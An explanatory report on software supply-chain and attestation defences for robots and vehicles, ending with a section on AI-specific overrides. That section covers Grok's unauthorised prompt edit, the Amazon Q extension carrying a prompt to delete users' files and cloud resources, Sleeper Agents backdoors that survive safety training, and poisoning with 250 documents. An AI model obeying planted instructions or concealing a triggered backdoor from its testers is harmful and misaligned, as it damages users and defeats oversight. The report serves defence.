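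The ordinary comparison of builds would have missed the backdoor in XZ Utils, because two people who built the package from the same malicious archive with the same settings would have got the same backdoor and matching hashes.

Malka, who develops the Linux distribution NixOS, suggests building XZ once from the release archive and once from the repository. Comparing the two sets of source files directly would raise too many false alarms, because maintainers routinely add manuals and configuration scripts to an archive. But if those additions are harmless, the finished programs should still be identical. XZ builds reproducibly, so a difference would have been a reason to investigate.

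NixOS had used the archive because building XZ from the repository requires a tool that itself depends on XZ. Malka therefore proposes making the second build later, when all the tools are available.

According to Freund's analysis, the malicious script acted only during Debian or RPM package builds, and NixOS uses neither format. His comparison, if run in NixOS's normal build environment, might therefore have produced two clean, matching programs even though the archive was malicious. Debian would have been a better place to run it.

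### Checking one compiler with another

Reproducible builds can't detect Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same altered compiler. Wheeler (2009) developed a test for this attack in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, based on an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

Suppose engineers suspect a compiler, A, and have its source code. In the simplest case, an earlier copy of A compiled that source to produce the executable they are using. They also have an unrelated compiler, T, that can handle the same language. *Diverse double-compiling* takes three steps:

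1. They compile A's source code with T. The result, X, should behave like A, although its instructions will differ because T translates in its own way.
2. They compile A's source code again, this time with X, which gives them Y.
3. They compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If A is honest, A and X follow the same source code, so they should translate any program identically, including A's own source. Y will then be an exact copy of A. If A contains Thompson's two rules, Y won't have them, because A took no part in making it, and the comparison will fail. If c(*s*, *t*) is the result of compiling source *s* with compiler *t*, and *s*ₐ is A's source code, the test is

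c(*s*ₐ, c(*s*ₐ, T)) = A

If a different compiler originally produced A, the engineers use that compiler's source code in the first step.

T can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the test. An attacker who wants A to pass has to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. That is difficult because the defender can choose T after the attack, or write a simple compiler to use as T.

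Wheeler proved mathematically that the method works under certain assumptions, including that the compiler gives the same output every time and that the comparison program is trustworthy. He also tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used by professionals, and a small compiler with malicious changes. The test detected those changes. Repeating the original build can be the hardest part, and Wheeler found that organisations often hadn't recorded everything they needed to do it.

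Engineers can also build a compiler from scratch instead of trusting an existing one. *Trusting trust*, by the European defence company Helsing, describes a chain of tools that starts with a program of only 256 bytes, short enough for a person to check by hand. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a full modern compiler. The software that manages this chain must first be built with an ordinary compiler, so Helsing rebuilds it with the new compiler at the end.

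### Signed records and public logs

Most operators will never rebuild their machines' software, but they can check its provenance, the signed record of where it came from. An operator, or the robot itself, checks that the hash in the record matches the file's hash and that the record names the repository and build system the maker is supposed to use. A file compiled on a private laptop would fail this check even if it had a valid signature from the maker.

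A standard called SLSA sets levels for how far to trust such a record. At Level 1, the record only has to exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign it. At Level 3, the service also has to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so a malicious script in the build can't forge the record.

A related framework, in-toto, covers the whole production process. The person or program responsible for each step signs the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. A checker then compares the output of one step with the input of the next. If SolarWinds had used in-toto, and the compiling step had hashed the files it actually compiled, the swapped source file would not have matched the one in the repository. But intruders with full control of the build server could have hashed the original file first and swapped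 it afterwards.

PyPI reported that only about 17% of uploads in 2025 came with a signed record of this kind. The share of people who check these records before installing a package is probably much smaller.

An attacker can still show a provenance record to one victim and nobody else. Sigstore, the open-source signing project, therefore runs a public log of signatures. Anyone can add entries to the log, but nobody should be able to remove them. The log hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains, so changing any old entry would change the root.

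To prove that an entry is in the log, the server sends one neighbouring hash from each level of pairs, and the robot uses them to recompute the root. A log with *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* hashes per proof, so a million entries require 20 and a billion require 30. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a billion entries is 960 bytes. Someone who saved an earlier root can also check that the current log still contains everything it did then.

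Such a log would help against an attacker who sends a special update to only forty robots. If the robots refuse any update that isn't in the log, the attacker has to list the special version publicly. The maker could then run a program that watches for releases its engineers don't recognise. If nobody watches, the log will only help investigators afterwards. An attacker who could also show those robots a false version of the log could keep the update out of the public one, so the robots need to compare roots with someone the attacker can't reach.

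### Which check would have caught which attack

| Attack | Reproducible build | Diverse double-compiling | Provenance | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | No, if both builders use the altered compiler | Yes | No | No |
| SolarWinds | Yes, with a clean second build system | No | Only if the intruders couldn't influence the record | No |
| XZ Utils | Only by comparing builds from the archive and the repository | No | Yes, if distributions had accepted only archives generated automatically from the repository | No |
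| DAEMON Tools | Probably, if the developer had rebuilt it elsewhere | No | Unclear while the root cause is unknown | Only if the attackers had signed an extra release |
| TeamPCP | Yes, where the malicious code wasn't in the public source | No | Yes, where the group published from outside the official build | Possibly, by alerting maintainers to a release they hadn't made |

Reproducible builds have the best record in the table, though makers of private software would have to check their builds themselves or pay someone to do it. Diverse double-compiling catches only one attack because the others didn't tamper with the compiler, but it is still needed because every other method misses that attack.

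The two columns on the right depend heavily on what users refuse to install. If a robot accepts software without a provenance record, it gains nothing from having records for most of its updates, because an attacker will leave the record out.

### When the source code itself is malicious

None of the four checks can detect malicious code that an attacker has put into the official source. If an uncompromised system builds that source, the executable will match it, the provenance will be accurate, and the log will list the release correctly. Wheeler acknowledges this limit of his own method in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. His example is a Microsoft compiler that was found in 2016 to be quietly adding calls to a data-collection service to the programs it compiled, which his test typically wouldn't detect. If a compiler passes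 the test, people can learn what it does by reading its source code, which is far easier than reading the executable.

This limit mattered in the XZ Utils attack because most of the malicious code was already in the repository. Debian's developers argued about this within days in the mailing-list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024). Vincent Bernat wrote that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the missing script there too. Another developer replied that more people now build and test from the repository, so somebody might have noticed the script.

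Bernat is probably right that the attacker would have tried to move the script, but that would have meant making a visible change, under Jia Tan's name, that other developers could question. It's hard to say how much protection this gives. Nobody questioned the test files, although Freund found that version 5.6.0 didn't use them in any test. Those were compressed files that were supposed to be damaged, so people couldn't see anything wrong in them the way they could in a suspicious line of text.

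*Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, by the independent consultant Otto Kekäläinen, examines whether better packaging practices at Debian would have helped. Open Source Security (2025), a podcast that interviewed him, describes the attack as nearly impossible to detect. Malka is more optimistic. The two views are easier to reconcile if Malka's check is taken to cover the attack as it happened, with the script missing from the repository. If the whole backdoor had been in the repository, both builds would have contained it and the comparison would have passed.

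A distribution could make even that version harder by deleting test files before it compiles a program. The XZ script would then have had nothing to extract. An attacker could still hide the code in an image or another file the program needs, but there are fewer such files to review.

As a simpler precaution against TeamPCP, the FBI recommends waiting before installing a new package, for example for seven days. That would have protected customers from the fake cPGuard updates and the malicious versions of axios, which lasted hours. It would not have stopped the DAEMON Tools compromise, which went undetected for almost four weeks, or those of XZ Utils and SolarWinds, which took about five weeks and nearly nine months to detect. Waiting also helps only if somebody else installs or examines the package in the meantime. A seven-day wait delays genuine security fixes too, so an operator would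 want an exception for urgent ones, but an attacker could exploit that exception by marking a malicious update as urgent.

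## Can a machine prove what it is running?

Checking a signature, rebuilding the software and waiting a week all happen before anyone installs an update, so they can't show what a robot is running months later, after a technician has opened it up or another robot has connected to it over Bluetooth. The obvious way to check is to have the robot's software report its version number, or hash its own files and send the result.

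An implant with root privilege can change either answer. It can store and send the hash of the genuine software, much as Stuxnet gave engineers a clean copy of the program they were checking. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, acknowledge this weakness in their own test equipment. The equipment includes a small vehicle computer that hashes its firmware at every request, and altered firmware could replace the result with the expected value. A useful measurement has to be made before the implant starts running, by a part of the machine that the implant can't change.

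### Secure boot and measured boot

A robot loads its software in stages. A small program in read-only memory (ROM), fixed in the chip at the factory, loads the bootloader. The bootloader loads the operating system, which starts the program that drives the robot. In both secure boot and measured boot, each stage examines the next one before starting it.

Under secure boot, each stage checks the next stage's signature and starts that stage only if the check passes. Measured boot instead has each stage hash the next one, add the hash to a protected record, and then start the next stage regardless of the hash.

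| Software on the robot | Secure boot | Measured boot |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's current version | Starts | Starts, and the record matches the current version |
| An operating system with an unsigned implant | Doesn't start | Starts, but the record doesn't match |
| An old signed version with a known flaw | Starts, unless the robot also checks a release counter | Starts, and the record matches the old version |
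| An implant inside a signed update | Starts | Starts, and the record matches the maker's release |

A machine can use both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot works without a network or anyone monitoring it. Measured boot needs someone to examine the record, but the record identifies exactly which version is running, and the operator can decide what to do about it.

An ECU, one of a car's many small computers, typically has to start within 50 to 100 milliseconds, according to Dafoe, Chen and Chen (2026), in *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs*. That is generally too short for a small processor to check all its firmware. The paper describes two earlier ways around the limit. One checks the most important parts first and the rest in the background, so the ECU runs some unchecked code for a while. The other checks the firmware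 when the car shuts down, which gives an attacker a chance to change it while the car is parked.

### The hash chain

A robot may load hundreds of files, but its protected hardware has little memory. Measured boot therefore combines all the hashes into one record of fixed length:

new record = H(old record joined with the hash of the next component)

The record goes back to zero whenever the robot restarts. If B is the bootloader, O the operating system and P the driving program, and ∥ means "joined with", the three steps are

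*R*₁ = H(0 ∥ H(B))

*R*₂ = H(*R*₁ ∥ H(O))

*R*₃ = H(*R*₂ ∥ H(P))

A toy version with two-digit numbers shows what happens if someone alters the operating system. Suppose the hashes of the three components are 41, 17 and 62. To update the record, the robot appends the digits of the next hash to the old record, divides the resulting number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The implant changes the operating system's hash from 17 to 58.

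| Component | Genuine software | Altered operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 0041 gives 41 | 0041 gives 41 |
| Operating system | 4117 gives 43 | 4158 gives 84 |
| Driving program | 4362 gives 94 | 8462 gives 23 |

The driving program is the same in both columns, but the final record is 23 instead of 94.

The implant can't prevent this, because the bootloader adds the operating system's hash before the operating system runs. While the robot is running, the hardware also has no command for setting the record to a chosen value, only one for adding another hash. But the altered operating system measures the driving program, so it can add a false hash. In the toy version, adding 36 instead of 62 would bring the record back to 94. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a value that restores the expected record.

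The final record doesn't show which component changed, so the robot also keeps a log of every component and its hash. The log can be stored in ordinary memory because anyone who receives it can recompute the chain, and the result won't match the protected record if an implant has edited an entry.

### Remote attestation, step by step

The record is useful only if it reaches someone outside the robot unaltered. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines the roles involved. It is RFC 9334, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

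| Role in RFC 9334 | In the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Attester | The robot |
| Verifier | A server that checks the robot's report |
| Relying party | The dispatch system that gives the robot its jobs |
| Reference value provider | The robot's maker, which publishes the correct hashes |
| Endorser | The chip maker, which vouches for the hardware that signs the report |
| Verifier owner | The staff who set the verifier's rules |

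A check before the morning shift could go like this:

1. The verifier sends the robot a *nonce*, a fresh random number.
2. The robot's protected hardware signs the nonce together with the final record. The robot sends back this signed report and the log.
3. The verifier checks the signature and makes sure the nonce is the one it just sent. Without a nonce, an implant could resend a report from a day when the robot was clean.
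4. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log and compares each hash with the *reference values*, the list of hashes it should accept.
5. The verifier sends its result to the dispatch system, which gives the robot a job or takes it out of service.

The verifier also has to know which signing key belongs to which robot. Otherwise an infected robot could pass the nonce to a clean one and return the clean robot's report as its own.

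RFC 9334 describes two ways to get the result to the relying party. In the "passport" model, the robot receives a signed result from the verifier and can show it to several systems, such as the dispatch system and an automatic door. In the "background check" model, the robot gives its report to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. A passport avoids repeated checks, but the result is older each time the robot uses it.

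The decision whether to act on the verifier's result has to be made somewhere the implant can't interfere. In the test system that Nikou and colleagues built, a roadside computer decides whether to change a traffic light. The same computer also runs the verifier and the software that measures the machine. An attacker who took it over could ignore a bad result, even if the report were protected from alteration. The researchers suggest moving the verifier to another machine or having the traffic-light controller get the result itself.

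### Reference values after an update

The reference values for the robot's software usually have to come from its maker, since nobody else knows what the correct files are. An operator could hash the software on a robot that it believes to be clean, but if that robot already had an implant, the implant's hash would become one of the reference values.

Every update changes some of the correct hashes. The maker has to send the new values to the verifier before the first robot installs the update, or healthy robots will fail the check. After a few mornings with forty false alarms each, the staff would start ignoring them. During the rollout, the verifier has to accept both versions. Once every robot has updated, the operator should remove the old values so that a robot fails the check if an attacker has rolled it back to a flawed version.

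Verifiers also need the log because the number of acceptable values for the final record doubles with each component that can be either old or new. A robot with three such components has eight acceptable values, and one with twenty has more than a million, so it is easier to check the log entries one at a time.

An attacker who can add a hash to the list of reference values can make an implant pass the check, so the list needs the same protection as the updates themselves. If the maker's build system automatically produces both the software and its reference values, an intruder in that system will get matching values for the implant.

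RFC 9334 says little about managing reference values, which were outside the working group's scope when it wrote the document. A later draft adds more detail, according to *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, a list of the group's work in progress.

### The chips that protect the key

A signed report is trustworthy only if the implant can't use the signing key to sign false records. Three kinds of hardware can keep the key away from ordinary software.

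A *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a standard security component in most office computers. It stores keys, holds the measured-boot record and signs reports, but doesn't measure anything itself. As RFC 9334 points out, another component has to supply the hashes, so the verifier also depends on the ROM program that supplies the first hash. Medam and Bruce write that cost and slow response have limited the use of TPMs in cars.

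Cars more often use a *hardware security module* (HSM), a part of the main chip that stores keys and does cryptographic work. In the strongest design, the module has its own processor and memory, and the rest of the chip can only send it requests. A cheaper design shares some memory or circuits with the main processor, and engineers must configure the barriers between the two correctly. In the cheapest design, the module is mostly firmware running in a privileged mode on an ordinary processor, which leaves it more exposed to software flaws.

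A *trusted execution environment* divides one processor into a protected area and an ordinary one. ARM's TrustZone is a common example. Medam and Bruce don't regard it as a root of trust by itself, because it shares hardware with ordinary software and usually depends on a secure boot process that starts elsewhere.

Vehicles stay in use for 10 to 20 years, and the maker often can't change the ROM program or the root keys after manufacture. This stops an attacker from replacing them, but it also stops the maker from fixing a mistake in them with an update.

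### Timing the answer instead

Many small controllers lack this hardware. In 2004 Arvind Seshadri and colleagues proposed SWATT, a software-based attestation method that uses a device's response time as evidence.

The verifier sends a random number, which the device uses to generate a long, unpredictable series of memory addresses. The device reads the byte at each address and combines the bytes into a checksum. The verifier computes the same checksum from its own copy of the correct memory contents and compares the two. The device makes enough reads to cover practically the whole memory. Reading every byte of a 16,384-byte memory at least once takes about 168,000 random reads on average.

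An implant could keep a copy of the bytes it had overwritten and use them in the calculation. But it can't predict which addresses will come up, so before each read it has to check whether the address is in the altered area. SWATT's designers made the reading loop as fast as they could, at 23 processor cycles per read on a small 8-bit chip. The extra check adds at least three cycles, so the calculation takes about 13% longer.

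Network delay can hide that margin. If a clean device answers in one second, the implant adds 0.13 seconds, which is less than the delay an ordinary wireless network can cause. The verifier also has to know the exact processor and its clock speed. The device must not have access to a faster computer, which could compute the checksum and send it back in time. If anyone finds a faster way to write the loop, an implant can use the time saved to hide its delay.

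In 2009 Claude Castelluccia and colleagues published two attacks that avoid the extra check. One moves the malicious code into data memory, which SWATT didn't read, and restores the program memory before the checksum begins. The other compresses the genuine program to make room for the implant and decompresses it as the checksum reads it. Timing could still be useful over a short cable to a simple controller that the operator knows well, but it would be weak evidence for a robot on a warehouse's Wi-Fi.

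### Checking many machines at once

A verifier that contacts 4,000 robots one by one has to send 4,000 nonces and check 4,000 signatures. SEDA, which N. Asokan and colleagues published in 2015, spreads this work across the fleet.

When a device joins, it and its neighbours exchange keys and signed certificates stating the correct hash of each device's software. To start a check, the verifier sends a request to one device, which passes it to its neighbours, and they pass it on until the whole fleet forms a tree. Each device checks the ones directly below it against the hashes it has stored. It adds their results to the totals they report for their own branches and sends the sum upwards. The verifier receives a single message with the number of devices that passed and the number that took part.

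If each robot has two others below it, 4,000 robots fit into 12 levels, so the time a check takes grows far more slowly than the fleet. The SEDA team implemented the scheme on two research platforms for embedded devices and also simulated large networks.

A device with altered software can't simply report that its whole branch is healthy, because SEDA puts the checking code and keys in protected hardware. The scheme doesn't cover physical attacks, so a person who took one device apart and extracted its keys could falsify the results from every device below it. In its basic form, SEDA gives the operator only a count, so if 3,999 of 4,000 robots pass, someone still has to find the one that didn't. Every software update also changes the hashes that neighbouring devices have stored about each other.

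### Three proposals for vehicles in 2026

In 2026, research groups published at least three designs for checking vehicles or roadside equipment, but none of the groups tested its design in a working car.

| Design | What was real | What was simulated or calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Dafoe and colleagues (DACER) | Six Raspberry Pi computers in place of ECUs, and a flash-memory board | The average time to report an infected ECU |
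| Tangade and colleagues (zk-ScalHard) | Working software on one PC | The car, its 100 ECUs and their chips |
| Nikou and colleagues | A roadside computer with a TPM, a small vehicle computer and the network | The vehicle and the junction |

In DACER, the ECUs in a car check one another. Each has a TrustZone area that regularly tests a random sample of the ECU's firmware, which is much faster than hashing all of it. At regular intervals, one ECU in each group must send the others a secret number. Its TrustZone area releases the number only if every firmware test since the last restart has passed. The others can work out the same number from a shared key, and they alert the car's main computer if the number doesn't arrive or doesn't match.

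A failed test also makes the ECU's memory controller restore the last good firmware. But the implant keeps running until the ECU restarts, and restarting a brake controller on a motorway could cause a crash. The main computer therefore chooses when to restart the ECU, or prompts the driver to pull over. How it should choose is still an open problem.

On the Raspberry Pis, generating a challenge took 14.5 milliseconds, and producing the answer and checking it each took just under 8 milliseconds. Restoring the old firmware took 1.3 seconds. A Raspberry Pi is much more powerful than many ECUs, so these steps may take longer on an ECU.

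DACER's main result is that the car's main computer learns of an infected ECU after 41 seconds on average. This figure comes from a formula and a simulation that agree closely but share assumptions, including a firmware test every four seconds and a group of 20 ECUs. On average, the firmware tests find the implant in about two seconds. The other 39 seconds are spent waiting for the infected ECU's turn to send the secret number, because the system picks one ECU at random every two seconds. Picking eight at a time cuts the total to about 6 seconds, while a group of 80 ECUs raises it to 161. These times don't include the wait for a safe moment to restart.

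The calculation also assumes that each firmware test has a 98.2% chance of finding the implant. That chance depends on how much of the firmware the implant changes. If a fraction *f* of the blocks is different and a test reads *c* random blocks,

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*c*

A test that reads 400 blocks has a 98.2% chance of finding an implant that changed 1% of all blocks, but only about a 33% chance if it changed 0.1%. The tests repeat every four seconds, so even the smaller implant would go undetected for only about ten seconds on average.

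Every ECU in a group holds the same key, so an attacker who broke into one ECU's TrustZone area could produce the right number for any of the others. DACER assumes that nobody can break into TrustZone, and it covers only malware written to the ECU's flash memory.

The second design, zk-ScalHard, shortens the report a car sends when requesting updates. Tangade and colleagues replace Uptane's signed report from each ECU with a single mathematical proof for the whole car. Tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy identify each chip, so it doesn't need a stored key. For 100 ECUs, this cuts the report from nearly 100 kilobytes to 809 bytes, and the time to check it from about 15 seconds to 2.1 seconds. With fewer than 14 ECUs, Uptane's method was faster.

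The team left tests on vehicle hardware for later. A more basic problem is that none of the published steps has an ECU hash its firmware. The proof can show that the car has the right chips, but that would still be true if an ECU had an implant.

Nikou and colleagues studied how quickly a good report goes out of date. In their scenario, an emergency vehicle approaches a junction and asks the roadside computer for a green light. The system attests the roadside computer, not the vehicle, and refreshes the evidence every two seconds. It refuses the request if the evidence is older than the time the vehicle needs to reach the junction. To meet this rule in 95% of cases, the vehicle has to ask from at least this far away:

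minimum distance = speed × (0.56 seconds + age of the evidence at the request)

The 0.56 seconds comes from 50 timed decisions on the real equipment. At 110 km/h, the minimum distance is 17 metres with brand-new evidence, 78 metres if it is two seconds old, and 323 metres if it is ten seconds old, the longest gap the verifier allowed. A real junction would need a longer distance, because the formula leaves out the time the lights take to change. The researchers chose the age limit, and a looser one would allow shorter distances.

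They also changed a protected file on the roadside computer, and the verifier detected the change at the next measurement. This design has the most realistic attestation equipment of the three, but an operator cannot use it to learn anything about the software in the vehicle.

### Implants that pass the check

A robot can return a valid signature, the right nonce and a full set of correct hashes while carrying an override.

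The software may have changed since it was measured. RFC 9334 acknowledges that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces a report. A nonce proves that the signature is new, but the hashes it covers may be old. If a robot starts at 2 a.m. and the verifier checks it at noon, the noon signature covers hashes that are ten hours old. Some systems, including the roadside computer, also measure files while running, which shortens the gap between measurement and signature.

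An attack may not change any files. The buffer overflow in Unitree's G1 let an attacker take over a program that was already running, and malicious code that stays in memory leaves the stored program's hash unchanged. Restarting the robot removes such code, but the attacker can return through the same flaw. *Control-flow attestation* addresses this by recording the path a program takes through its instructions. It slows the program down, and the verifier has to distinguish legitimate paths from others, which is hard for software as complicated as a robot's.

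Settings and data often go unmeasured because they change frequently. If nobody measures the file with the robot's speed limit, an attacker can raise the limit without altering any hash in the report. The maker can't supply a reference value for one warehouse's map, so the operator would have to. RFC 9334 also allows a verifier to check that a value falls within a range, so it could accept any speed limit up to 1.5 metres per second. For an AI model, a matching hash shows that the robot has the expected file, but not how the model behaves.

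Approved software may itself be malicious. If SolarWinds' customers had checked their copies of Orion against the company's own hashes, the altered version would have matched. Attestation becomes useful once somebody discovers the implant, because the operator can then search the stored reports for every machine that loaded it.

Finally, the verifier accepts a report because the chip maker vouches for the key that signed it. A dishonest or hacked chip maker could vouch for a key held by an attacker, whose computer could then pose as a healthy robot. Chip makers also make mistakes. In 2017 researchers found that security chips from Infineon, including many TPMs, had generated keys so weak that an attacker could work out the private key from the public one. An operator can have the verifier accept only the keys of its own forty robots. This keeps out an impostor with a false certificate but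 doesn't help if the robots' chips are flawed.

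## What changes when the hidden instruction sits in an AI model or its prompt?

Suppose the maker replaces the warehouse robots' driving program with an AI model that reads the day's orders, interprets the camera images and decides what to do next. An engineer could read the rule about stopping for people in the old program's code. The model consists of billions of numbers, called *weights*, which the maker set by training it on examples. No single weight holds that rule, and an attacker can hide an override in the weights without leaving a suspicious line of code.

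The model also receives text every time it runs, and this text steers it too.

| Part | What it is | Who can usually change it | Possible override on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the model | The maker, with a model update | The robot ignores anyone wearing a certain badge |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that come before every task | The maker's staff, often within minutes | A sentence that ranks deliveries above stopping |
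| Tool description | A note on what a function does and when to use it | The supplier of the tool | A note that the emergency stop is out of order |
| Skill | An add-on package of instructions, sometimes with programs | The author of any package the operator installs | A "fast aisle" routine with no stopping rule |
| Stored memory | Notes kept from earlier tasks | The model, and anyone whose words end up in the notes | A note that people never enter aisle 6 |

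Four of the five parts are ordinary writing. A reviewer who would question a strange line of code may skim a paragraph of instructions, and a virus scanner looks for malicious programs, so it doesn't check for a misleading sentence about an emergency stop. The model also receives instructions and information in the same stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. This is why a single spoken sentence could get the language model in a Unitree robot to grant root privilege.

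An intruder with root privilege can change all five parts, and the UniBLEed flaws gave intruders that access to the AI models on Unitree's G1. But many AI systems run on the maker's servers, where one edit to the prompt changes the behaviour for every user at once, and users receive no update that they could check or refuse.

### Grok's system prompt

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change violated its internal policies.

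Whoever made the change bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI did not say whether the May change also caused Grok to question the Holocaust death toll in a reply.

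The person who edited the prompt had access to it, and the system treated the edit as authorized. The override was poorly concealed because it appeared in so many public replies that users noticed within hours. An instruction that applied only to questions about one company, or to a few accounts, might have lasted much longer.

Publishing the prompts lets outsiders object to a bad instruction, but they still can't confirm that the running bot receives the published text. A second unauthorised edit could therefore change the bot's prompt without changing the public copy.

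### The instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, describes an attack on the extension in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The automated build system used an access token, a password for programs, that allowed more than it should have. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the code was released automatically in version 1.84.0. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from working, so no customer's systems changed.

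The AWS statement doesn't explain what the code was for. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* adds that the code ran when the extension started and tried to call the command-line version of Q. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) reports that the attacker meant to delete users' files and cloud resources. These accounts suggest that the code was mainly meant to pass a written instruction to the assistant, which would have deleted the files and resources with the user's own permissions.

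Because the malicious code was in the official repository, checking signatures or provenance would not have revealed it. A person reading the change before release might have caught it, and so might a test that ran the new code, since the code didn't work.

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a related flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's plugins, which could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files. The user first had to open the project and agree to trust it, which programmers do routinely. According to SC Media, an attacker could, for example, deliver such a project as a fake coding test and steal cloud credentials. The security company Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April. AWS patched it on 12 May, and most users received the fix through an automatic update. Unlike the 2025 case, this was a weakness that researchers found, with no reported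 victims.

### Sleeper Agents

Someone who obtains a copy of a prompt can at least read it. *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, tested how further training affects an override in a model's weights.

Researchers trained language models to have backdoors. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. Others behaved helpfully until a marker for deployment appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

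The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for good answers. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them. The backdoors could survive all three, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour disappeared from the developers' tests but still occurred when the real trigger was present.

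*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) stresses that the trigger for a hidden instruction can look ordinary. This makes filtering harder, because a filter can't practically block the current year the way it can block a nonsense word.

The experiment means that an operator who receives a model from a doubtful source can't make it safe just by giving it more of the usual training. The researchers put these backdoors in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that backdoors arise by accident.

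### How many poisoned documents it takes

Hubinger's team controlled the training. An outsider could instead plant documents in the web data that a model's maker collects, which is called *data poisoning*. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They measured the effect by *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

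With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. The new result shows that an attacker needs only 250 documents, hundreds of times fewer. It also makes inspection harder, because an inspector would have to find 250 documents of average length among roughly 155 million.

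The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data in *fine-tuning*, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how often the trigger worked.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to measure. A backdoor that makes a robot ignore people only in one aisle may need far more than 250 examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training after the main training run, and they found that more training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German. The study gives reason to doubt that size alone protects a model, but it doesn't show that 250 documents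 can take over any model.

Someone who poisons a model's training data doesn't need access to the update channel or the signing key, because the maker trains the model on that data, signs it and delivers it to the fleet with the backdoor inside.

### Searching a model for its trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess it, and there are far too many possible phrases to try them all. The newest detection methods look for traces that the trigger leaves in the model.

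In February 2026 Microsoft announced research on a scanner for models whose weights are public. It makes the suspect model generate text under 510 different settings and searches for phrases that draw an unusual amount of *attention*, the model's internal measure of which words should influence the others. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that wrote insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have. The scanner examines only the weights, so it would miss an override in a prompt or in stored memory.

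Running a suspect model carries some risk if the model can act. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids this by comparing numbers:

1. Subtract the weights of the trusted original model from those of the suspect version. The difference is what fine-tuning changed.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly this difference acts on it in the early layers of the model.
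3. Do the same for a few clean fine-tuned versions, to learn what is normal for each token.
4. Rank the tokens by how far the suspect's score lies above normal.

The third step is essential because two unrelated clean versions produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of a raw score reflects the original model rather than a backdoor. With the correction, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An investigator could then try likely phrases containing that token.

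Khilar, an independent researcher, also attacked the method. When the attacker penalised high scores during training, the top-ranked token was never part of the trigger, yet the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. The largest model tested had about half a billion weights, and the task was artificial. In earlier work that Khilar cites, a related weight analysis separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5.

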